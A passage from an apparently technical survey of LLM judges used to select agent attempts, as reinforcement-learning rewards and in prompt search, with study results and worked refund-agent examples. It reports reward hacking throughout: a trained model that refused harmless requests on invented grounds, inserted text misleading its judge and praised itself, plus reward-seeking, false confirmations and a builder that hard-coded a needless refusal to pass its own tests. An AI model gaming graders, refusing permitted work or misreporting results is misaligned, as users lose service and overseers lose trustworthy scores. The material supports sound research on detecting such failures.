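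Pairwise comparisons lost their advantage over single scores when Landesberg tested best-of-four selection strictly, with all six possible comparisons for each prompt. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1 mini recovered 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with single scores. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with single scores. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens.

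Some of this reversal may be chance, given the small samples. Choosing among four responses is also harder for a pairwise judge, because it has to combine six verdicts, and one or two mistakes can keep the best response from being chosen. The original gain may also have come partly from a better model. If GPT-4.1 nano produced the single scores in the 7,000-pair test, as the 2025 paper suggests, and GPT-5 made the comparisons, then that test changed both the format and the judge, whereas the strict tests used the same model for both formats. GPT-5's recovery of 79.8% with single scores in the strict test, against 21.0% for the judge in the main study, fits this explanation.

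Judges can also give finer scores without choosing a winner. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Two attempts whose most likely score is 5 will usually get different averages if the judge is 90% sure of the 5 for one and 60% sure for the other. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks in a command-line terminal, an ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of pairs, while the averaged scores never tied. One averaged score was about as accurate as the mean of 16 ordinary ones.

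In one case, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. Of two attempts, only the correct one had checked its results against the original query. An ordinary judge with a five-point scale tied them in 88 of 100 trials and preferred the correct one in the other 12, so breaking the ties by coin flip would give the correct choice about 56% of the time. Averaged scores on a 20-point scale never tied, but they favoured the correct attempt in only 77 trials and the wrong one in 23.

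### Selecting among agents' attempts

Task difficulty explains most of the variation in agents' success too. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 runs by coding agents and found that roughly 71% to 82% of the variance in success lay between tasks (an intraclass correlation of 0.71 to 0.82). They trained models to predict success from the first part of a run and measured within-task AUC, the chance that a successful run scores higher than a failed run at the same task. After 20,000 tokens, a fine-tuned language model had a within-task AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing, although early behaviour modestly improved predictions across tasks. A judge of finished work has much more evidence, but it too could fail to distinguish good from bad attempts at the same task while performing well across tasks.

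Two studies report random, selected and perfect success on the same sets of attempts, which makes it possible to calculate recovery:

| Study and attempts | Random | Judge's choice | Perfect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues, 16 by Qwen3-32B | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 63% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, 16 by Qwen3-Coder | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
| Kwok and colleagues, 5 by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
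| Kwok and colleagues, 1 each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The GPT-5.5 attempts are from Terminal-Bench and the others from SWE-bench Verified.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each code repository and write a checklist for a good fix. The criteria, each weighted from 1 to 3, covered which files should change, what the issue required, whether the patch weakened any tests, and how the code should behave when it runs. GPT-5 then marked every patch against the checklist without running the code, and the score was the weighted share of criteria met.

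The checklist beat four other methods. For Qwen3-32B, having GPT-5 score the patches without a checklist reached 37.1%, a recovery of 50%. Running tests that Claude had written reached 33.6%, a recovery of 38%, barely more than picking the patch most similar to the others (33.2%). Running code isn't always better than reading it, because tests written by a model can fail to run or fail to separate good patches from bad ones.

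Here too, the checklist was less effective at selecting patches than its overall figure suggests. Across all of Qwen3-32B's patches, it scored a random correct patch above a random incorrect one 88.6% of the time, but selecting patches by its scores missed more than a third of the possible gain.

These judges were much stronger than the agents they judged. Kwok and colleagues instead used Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among attempts by stronger models, including GPT-5.5. That may be why their recovery was lower, but the benchmarks, numbers of attempts and methods also differed. A developer with a judge far stronger than the agent should also consider whether the judge's model could do the task itself.

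Kwok and colleagues' result on SWE-bench Verified also shows why the choice of baseline matters. The three attempts came from different models, and choosing among them at random succeeded on 76.1% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three models, succeeded on 76.8%, so the judge's real advantage over always using Opus was 1.4 points, or about seven of the 500 tasks.

A small judge trained for the purpose can do better than a large general one. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) used human-verified labels for the steps of agent runs to train Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model that detects mistakes. Choosing attempts by Scout's scores raised success by 8.4 points on Terminal-Bench (to 90.2%), 2.4 points on SWE-bench (to 78.0%) and 3.1 points on BixBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks (to 53.2%). On all three, Scout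 chose better than the large general-purpose models the researchers tested. Scout had no training on scientific tasks, so the gain on BixBench, though small, suggests that some of its skill transfers.

Another approach gives the judge tools to check each attempt. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model turn the task into a list of requirements without seeing the agent's account of its work. Other model calls then tested those requirements on a reconstruction of the final system state, and ordinary code combined the results into a verdict. They compared this with Kwok and colleagues' method on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, with five attempts at each and the same underlying model. All five attempts passed on 50 tasks and all failed on three, which left 36 where the choice mattered. The tool-using judge chose a passing attempt on 30 of those, and Kwok and colleagues'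 method did so on 24.

The scoring rule probably exaggerates that difference. Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the attempts tied for first place had passed. A judge that gave every attempt the same verdict would therefore have scored 36 out of 36. Their judge uses five verdicts and breaks ties only by counting minor violations, so it probably ties much more often than a judge with continuous scores. Choosing at random among the tied attempts would have been a fairer test.

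The six failures occurred even though the judge had tools. In two, the judge accepted a failed attempt after checking it against files the agent had left behind. In two others, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read a requirement too literally, and in the last two it could not run the decisive checks. The judge also found an input for which the required equation did not hold in a solution that the benchmark had passed. It rejected the solution, and a benchmark would count that rejection as the judge's error.

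More attempts can produce large gains when a single attempt usually fails. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), single attempts succeeded 22.9% of the time. When the best judge chose from ten attempts, its choice succeeded 45.5% of the time. A rubric-based judge using Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 7.1 points worse. The test covered only 14 tasks, so the exact gains are uncertain.

### What to measure before using a judge

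A team can test how well a judge selects among attempts by generating several attempts at each of a sample of tasks and checking the true outcome of every attempt. Only tasks with both successes and failures are informative, so the sample has to be larger than it may seem. Sun and colleagues' 30 out of 36, for instance, has a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 92%, which doesn't account for the generous treatment of ties.

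Landesberg suggests that best-of-four selection becomes worthwhile at a within-task correlation of about 0.4. That threshold is only a rough guide. The same analysis implies that a correlation of 0.17 is enough for 25% recovery, while the judge in the main study had 0.27 and recovered 21.0%. It is safer to measure recovery directly and to report:

- the success rates of a random attempt, the judge's choice and a perfect choice from the same attempts, with recovery and a confidence interval based on resampling whole tasks;
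- the number of attempts per task, and the number of tasks with both successes and failures;
- the within-task correlation, or within-task AUC for pass/fail outcomes, alongside the overall figure;
- how often the judge ties two attempts, how often it ties for first place, and how the team breaks those ties;
- which models produced the attempts and, if there were several, how often the best one succeeds alone;
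- what supplied the true outcome, and what the extra attempts and judging cost per task.

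## Training a model on a judge's scores

A judge's mistake affects only one request when a developer uses the judge to select among attempts, but in reinforcement learning it changes the model's weights and so can affect every later request. Most of the experiments below train small models that write single answers, so a judge of long agent runs may do better or worse.

### The training loop

Many recent experiments use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For the refund agent, one step would go as follows:

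1. The current model attempts the same request several times, say eight.
2. The judge scores each attempt.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that attempts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.
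5. The updated model attempts the next requests, and the loop continues for hundreds of steps.

Suppose the judge passes six of the eight attempts, of which five are correct refunds and one is a false confirmation. The average score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of 0.58 and each failure has an advantage of −1.73. Training therefore reinforces the false confirmation as strongly as each correct refund.

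Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies slight preferences. If seven attempts score 0.90 and one scores 0.92 because its closing message is more polite, that attempt has an advantage of 2.65. A single pass among seven failures would get the same advantage. If all eight attempts tie, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

Training searches for judge errors much more thoroughly than selection does because it is repeated. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 contains a trick that always earns the top mark. Best-of-eight selection would include the trick in at most 0.8% of requests, however long the agent stays in service. A training step with 64 attempts would include it about once every 16 steps. If each step then raises the odds of the trick by 10% on average, the model uses it in 93% of attempts after 100 steps. What the model learns on one request also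 carries over to others, and its new outputs may be unlike any the developer used to test the judge.

### Checks against real answers

When mathematics problems have known answers, researchers can check directly whether the solutions a judge approves are correct. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school word problems. The judges saw each problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer. Wang tested 12 pairs of judge and model, usually for 150 to 250 training steps, and checked accuracy on 200 other problems.

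The smaller model started at 33% accuracy. By step 150 its results were:

| Judge | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | True accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 30% |
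| Qwen, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% |

Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers. At that threshold, the false acceptance rate of the best judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, rose from 16% to 47% with the smaller model and from 22% to 54% with the larger one. The other judges' rates ended higher, between 76% and 99%. The wrong answers were mostly fluent. The best judge accepted one that had every quantity right but gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

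No pair gained more than four percentage points in average accuracy at any check. To test whether the judges' scores were the cause, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger model then gained 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge rewards had kept it from improving as much as it could. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its lack of progress may have had other causes.

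Training did make the models more consistent. When the larger model sampled answers at random, 50 training steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge raised its accuracy by 23 points. The accuracy of its most likely answers rose by only 3.5 points, a difference that chance could explain. Training had mainly made the model more likely to give the answer it already ranked highest, which would still help users who receive sampled answers.

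A judge can fail as a reward even when it has the correct answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs across four models and four mixtures of rewards. Where the reward covered factual questions, GPT-4o compared the model's answer with the reference answer. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, judged accuracy on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5% to about 95% shortly after step 400.

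Su then checked 150 answers from the end of training. GPT-4o passed 31.3% of them, but only 6.7% of the 150 contained the reference answer or its main words. Before training, those rates were 5.3% and 8.0%. About 85% of the answers GPT-4o passed after training lacked the reference answer. Su does not explain why the pass rate in this sample was so far below the 95% peak, but both rates are far higher than the model's accuracy.

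The model had learned to write longer answers with headings, bold text and bullet points. To test whether the layout was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat answers from other runs without changing their content, and the judged accuracy of those runs rose by 7 to 13 points. Some of that rise could be genuine if GPT-4o added correct facts while reformatting. Noise in the verdicts was not the cause, since GPT-4o gave 95–97% of the answers the same grade five times in a row.

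Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and has not seen the problem since. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the change worked, because only one run in 16 had gone wrong before. At that rate, 20 runs in a row would be clean more than a quarter of the time even if the new prompt made no difference.

Wang's runs used scores from real judges instead of a word-overlap formula like Nagori's, so they are better evidence that training on a judge can destroy accuracy, although those judges were very weak by current standards.

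### Reasoning judges and a gold judge

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so researchers often treat a stronger model's judgments as the ground truth. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as this gold judge. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's reasoning.

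Reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge about equally well on existing responses. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8, while reasoning judges with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters scored 85.9 and 89.3, respectively.

Reasoning and non-reasoning judges gave very different results as training rewards. Liu and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. With non-reasoning judges, most models eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they were trained on, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger non-reasoning judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but none prevented the decline. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

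A Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge stopped doing what users asked, even though the reasoning judges had solved the problem by the experiment's own measure. The researchers inspected 100 of the model's responses and found that it consistently refused harmless requests on invented grounds, added text that misled the judge about the rules, and praised its own response. The gold judge's prompt already warned about manipulative content, and further warnings aimed at this behaviour didn't help.

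The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which a model, here GPT-4.1, compares each response with one from a baseline system. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%, but only 39.1% on a set of hard prompts. Another Llama model, which had also learned to manipulate the pairwise reasoning judge it was trained with, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% of OpenAI's o3.

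Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge must learn from the gold judge's reasoning to be effective. When they trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, agreement was 85.1 and 86.0, and the models trained on their scores overoptimised in the usual way. A less flattering explanation is that a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also acquire its weaknesses, so the same outputs mislead both.

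A stronger judge is therefore not ground truth. A falling gold score is a useful warning, but a rising one is weak evidence of real improvement if the gold judge is another language model. Someone developing a refund agent with a stronger model as the final check could see both scores rise while customers stopped getting refunds. Comparing the database with its correct state would reveal the failure immediately.

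### Rubric rewards

A judge should be harder to deceive when it gives a verdict on each of a rubric's many specific criteria than when it gives one vague score. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria the judge marks as met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways this can go wrong. In the first, which they call verifier failure, the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet. In the second, the judge applies every criterion correctly, but the rubric omits something important. For example, a refund rubric might award points for apologising, explaining the policy and stating the refund amount, but have no criterion against promising a second refund.

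One experiment measured verifier failure by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o mini, matched a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, matched the panel on 92% of the criteria in each field. The panel played no part in training.

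Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave full credit when only part of a criterion was met, treated implied content as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

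Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the final check, when it reached 0.316. This is one of the clearer successes for rubric rewards, and it came from using a better judge with the same rubrics.

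But the same strong-judge medical run shows that a rubric can miss declines in quality. The panel judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

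This is probably because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than everything it should avoid. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, so a longer answer could score higher even if it added false claims. HealthBench has a similar but weaker imbalance, which may be why its scores kept rising. The panel's judgements without a rubric aren't ground truth either, and each training condition had only one run. Still, even with incomplete rubrics, a stronger judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality on medical questions and reduced it further in science.

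Real judges have many flaws, which makes it hard to tell which one a model will exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced one known bias at a time, adding 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature: certain words, a warm tone, self-praise or a particular format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each bias on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench.

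The model exploited the planted bias in six of the eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It started sooner when the feature the judge favoured was already more common in good responses. In the instruction-following runs, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful responses, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful responses, and the model didn't exploit it until step 478. A developer could check for this correlation before training, although the evidence for it as a warning sign comes from only six runs.

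The runs without a planted bias show that the ordinary rubric reward worked:

| Training reward | Instruction-following score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Rubric judge with word bias | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Rubric judge with self-praise bias | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Each column comes from training on the matching dataset. Self-praise did the most harm on both datasets, even though the model learned it late in training. Some of this damage did not show up in Arena-Hard scores. After the instruction-following runs, the model trained with the self-praise bias scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, against 8.5 for the one trained without a planted bias.

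A fixed rubric makes it easier for a model to find a shortcut and rely on it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, propose removing a random part of each rubric at every training step. All attempts in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A template that satisfies a single criterion gains nothing on steps that omit that criterion, while a generally better answer still scores well.

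The study trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge every 20 steps. The table gives the highest gold score in 600 steps and the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, both as percentages.

| Model and subject | No dropout: peak | No dropout: late | Half dropped: peak | Half dropped: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
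| 8 billion, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Dropout usually reduces the decline in gold score but doesn't stop it. Without dropout, the largest model's medical gold score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score on the same test kept rising to 72%. Late in the science run, every response from the model trained without dropout reached the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

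Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that removing similar criteria as a block raised gold scores and reduced false credit at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria on which attempts differed most had the opposite effect. With the largest model, the late medical score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 from ordinary training.

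### Static accuracy and training results

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, report that reward models' scores on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of the models trained on their rewards. A developer choosing a judge before training may therefore be unable to rely on its accuracy on stored outputs.

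Large differences in judge accuracy seem to matter. Mahmoud and colleagues' more accurate judge produced better models in both subjects. In Wang's 12 pairs, judges better at separating right from wrong answers before training were less deeply fooled afterwards, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Small differences are much less informative. Liu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than their 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet gold-judge scores fell only for the models trained with the non-reasoning judge.

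A judge's accuracy doesn't measure how widely its scores are spread. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that training can be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if it gives the trained model's outputs nearly equal scores. A less accurate reward model that separates the outputs more clearly can produce faster improvement. The spread depends on the model being trained, so the best judge for one model may be a poor choice for another.

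The direction of the judge's errors also matters, because accepting wrong answers can reward guessing. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), models learned to answer factual questions or admit that they didn't know. One judge initially accepted 70–80% of their answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained on its scores learned to answer everything. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1 point, a rejected one loses 1, and admitting ignorance earns 0. If the model is right 30% of the time, guessing loses 0.4 points on average with accurate grading. A judge that accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones would accept 65% of guesses, so guessing would earn 0.3 points on average.

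A judge can also reach correct verdicts through bad reasoning. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that such judges generalise less well in training, and propose checking how closely a judge's reasons match those of human evaluators. Liu and colleagues' results complicate this, because a judge can match another judge's reasoning and inherit its faults.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) sets a more useful standard. About 80% of the responses that a judge scores at 0.8 should be correct, and this should remain true as the model changes. The second condition is harder to meet. Wang adjusted every judge's scores to fit the models' answers before training, but false acceptance still rose sharply.

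### KL penalties, ensembles and early stopping

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives output x the probability

P*(x) = Q(x) e^(J(x)/β) / Z,

where Q is the original model's probability, J is the judge score and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows because the training objective for any policy P equals β log Z − β KL(P‖P*), which is highest when P is P*. True quality appears nowhere in the formula. Two outputs with the same judge score gain in the same proportion, even if only one of them is correct.

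A refund agent whose judge slightly prefers false confirmations shows what the penalty can do:

| Result | Original share | Judge score | Share with β = 0.1 | Share with β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | 60% | 0.9 | 96% | 29% |
| Honest failure | 39% | 0.2 | under 1% | under 1% |
| False confirmation | 1% | 1.0 | 4% | 71% |

The stronger penalty works very well here because false confirmations start out rare. But the right β depends on how common the exploit is and how highly the judge scores it, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

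Experiments have been less encouraging than this example. Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the gold score declined at every weight. Gao and colleagues also found no measurable gain in gold score from a KL penalty. These results don't rule out a benefit from stronger penalties, though these would also limit real improvement.

Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, as with Li's majority votes. Suppose three judges each accept 30% of a certain kind of false confirmation. If their errors are independent, all three accept only 2.7% of them, but if all three accept the same ones, the figure stays at 30%. Liu and colleagues' deceptive responses, which had developed against a small Qwen judge, also fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so an ensemble of those three would probably have approved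 many of them. A panel as varied as Mahmoud and colleagues' should be harder to deceive, but it needs three calls to expensive models for every attempt.

Early stopping can preserve a gain that further training would lose. In Yang and colleagues' science run with the largest model, stopping at the peak would have kept a gold score of 67.5, compared with a late average of 57.4 with dropout. The peak is hard to recognise, though, because their gold judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge and they could afford it only for periodic checks. Such checks have to continue, because in Su's run the judge's scores looked normal for about 400 steps before they jumped.

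A model can keep improving at its real task after it starts exploiting the judge. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the judge had already become substantially easier to fool before accuracy on the training attempts peaked. A developer who stops training at the first sign of exploitation may therefore lose some of the real improvement.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no other judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. During training, this measure closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. The weak training judge's scores kept rising until about the end, so they couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Because the signal measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, it can't be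 expected to reveal harm the rubric doesn't cover.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2026) reports that, on 1,200 human-labelled examples from language models, 74.2% of its method's alarms were correct and the method caught 78.6% of the cases of gaming. Acting on the alarms raised the models' win rate with human evaluators by 8.3 points. About a quarter of the alarms were false, so they are better used to trigger a check of true outcomes than to end training automatically.

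### Learning to please the grader

The exploits described so far are habits that happened to score well, such as writing longer answers. A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader scores highly and producing that. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one kind of behaviour and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Versions from later in the run followed the grader more often. Since all the versions came from a single run, the result doesn't show how common the tendency is.

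*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, uses a mathematical framework to predict that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Training the refund agent with many different judges might remove its habit of false confirmations, because a trick that fools one judge may fail with another, but it might still teach the agent to look for signs of what each judge checks. Such an agent could also behave differently in a final test if it recognised the test, so the developer would need to check databases from ordinary requests as well.

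## Improving prompts and agent programs by search

Many developers can't train the model behind their agent, because another company runs it, but they can rewrite the instructions and code around it. In a search loop, a language model proposes rewrites, which are kept or discarded based on a score. The search never changes the agent model's weights, so all its changes, good or bad, are in text that a person can read.

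### The search loop

*GEPA* (2025) introduced a prompt-search method of the same name, and Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, describe how it works. For the refund agent, it would go as follows:

1. The pool of candidates starts with a single prompt.
2. The search program picks a prompt from the pool and runs the agent with it on a small batch of requests.
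3. A second model reads the prompt, the agent's responses and their scores, and writes a revised prompt.
4. The agent handles the same batch with the revised prompt. If the average score doesn't rise, the program discards the revision.
5. If the score does rise, the program scores the revision on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool.
6. When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

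In step 2, the program considers only prompts that hold the top score on at least one validation request. A prompt that is mediocre overall can therefore still be chosen for revision if it handles partial refunds better than any other. The validation set guards against prompts that happen to suit one batch, but not against an error the judge makes on every batch, because the same judge scores the batches and the validation set.

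On six tasks, *GEPA* beat reinforcement learning with GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, using up to 35 times fewer runs. Biddulph and Carroll found that reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model as prompt search, but in two of their three tests no prompt fully matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached. A search with fewer runs has fewer chances to find a rare judge error by chance, but the model that writes the revisions can read the scores and infer what the judge scores highly.

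*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) searches over whole programs. A coding agent edits its own code, and each working child joins an archive with its score on a set of programming tasks. The chance that an agent becomes the next parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is its score and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that scores 50% and has three children gets a weight of 0.125, about the same as a childless one that scores 30% (0.119). This keeps the search from spending its whole budget on an early leader. The scores came from the benchmark's own tests, not from a judge, and one search on SWE-bench cost about $22,000.

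### Self-refinement

An early finding on judge errors came from a simpler loop, in which a model revises a single text. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge of 23 college application essays. The judge scored each essay and suggested changes, the author rewrote it, and the cycle repeated five times. Three people graded each version with the same rubric. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. This divergence is known as in-context reward hacking because it happens within a conversation, without any training.

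The shared conversation seems to have caused much of the inflation, since a separate copy of the judge that saw only the current essay gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when author and judge saw the same number of past rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. It was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but in that case the human scores were rising by the end. Both models are old and the study covers only one kind of text, but giving the judge a fresh context for each verdict is an easy precaution.

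Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a bad instruction in an agent's prompt affects every later customer, whereas a misleading revision of an essay affects only that essay. Wahi adds that a developer can read a prompt and restore an earlier version, whereas a model's weights are hard to interpret. However, limiting the size of each prompt edit is a poor substitute for a KL penalty, because one new line can change an agent's behaviour a great deal and a long addition may hardly change it.

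### Tests that the builder writes

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) studies models that both improve an agent and write the tests that score it. In each of seven business tasks, such as checking supplier invoices or helping bank customers, a builder model interviews a simulated client, explores the client's systems and writes an agent. It then writes test cases and scoring scripts, and revises the agent to score higher on them. Afterwards, the researchers run the finished agent on cases the builder never had.

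Of 132 builds with a recorded self-test, 86 (65%) scored at least 99% on it, after an average of 2.5 rounds of testing. Of these, 26 reached that score in the first round, before any revision. The median self-test had 7.5 cases. GPT-5.5 scored near the maximum on its own test in 18 of 21 builds, but its agents averaged 24.4% on the held-out cases.

Once an agent gets full marks on a test, the test can't guide further improvement, because no revision can score higher. Full marks on eight cases are also weak evidence of quality. Even if the cases were a fair sample, an agent with a true success rate of 69% would pass all eight about 5% of the time. The builders' cases were probably not a fair sample, because a builder can't write a test for a requirement it never learned about, and the best builder drew out only 65% of the client's requirements, compared with 83% for people doing the same job.

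Srivastava and colleagues checked whether self-scores moved in the same direction as held-out scores across 24 revision steps from 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8. They excluded eight builds that had reached the maximum score on their tests immediately. Both scores changed in 11 steps, and they moved the same way in 10 of those. In another six steps, the builder accepted a revision because its self-score rose, but the held-out score didn't change. From the first version to the last, builds gained an average of 16.9 points on the builder's own test and 3.2 points on the held-out cases. One build on the invoice task gained 54.9 points on its own test and nothing on the held-out one.

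These self-written tests therefore showed the direction of a change much better than its size. The evidence comes from one model and few steps. Language models also do some of the held-out scoring in five of the seven tasks, and all of it in one of those five. Code alone scores the other two, where held-out gains averaged 6.0 points for airline service and 0.5 for banking.

Chance alone can produce part of such a gap. Suppose a search tries 20 refund prompts that all succeed on 60% of requests, and tests each on eight cases. If the results are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one prompt passes seven or more. The best prompt would then have a measured success rate of at least 87.5%, even though the search had not improved anything.

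A faulty test can also make the agent worse. In one banking build, GPT-5.5 assumed that the agent couldn't look up customers by email or name, although the tools for this existed. One of its five test scenarios rewarded the agent for asking for a customer ID instead. During optimisation, the builder hard-coded a refusal to look up customers any other way. The self-score rose from 0.785 to 0.976 and then to 1.0, and the optimiser reported nothing left to fix. On the held-out test, the agent succeeded in 5 of 97 scenarios. The refusal appeared in at least two of the failures, but the researchers don't know how many it caused.

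### The effect of self-optimisation

Srivastava and colleagues also compared builds with the optimisation step on and off. They used three models, each in the researchers' own builder program and in the model developer's coding program, with three builds per task and setting. The table gives the average change in held-out score, in percentage points, from switching optimisation on.

| Model and builder program | Change | 95% interval |
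|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, researchers' program | −9.4 | −21.0 to +2.2 |
| Opus 5, Claude Code | +2.9 | −4.4 to +10.1 |
| Opus 4.8, researchers' program | −2.7 | −15.7 to +10.4 |
| Opus 4.8, Claude Code | −1.4 | −14.6 to +11.7 |
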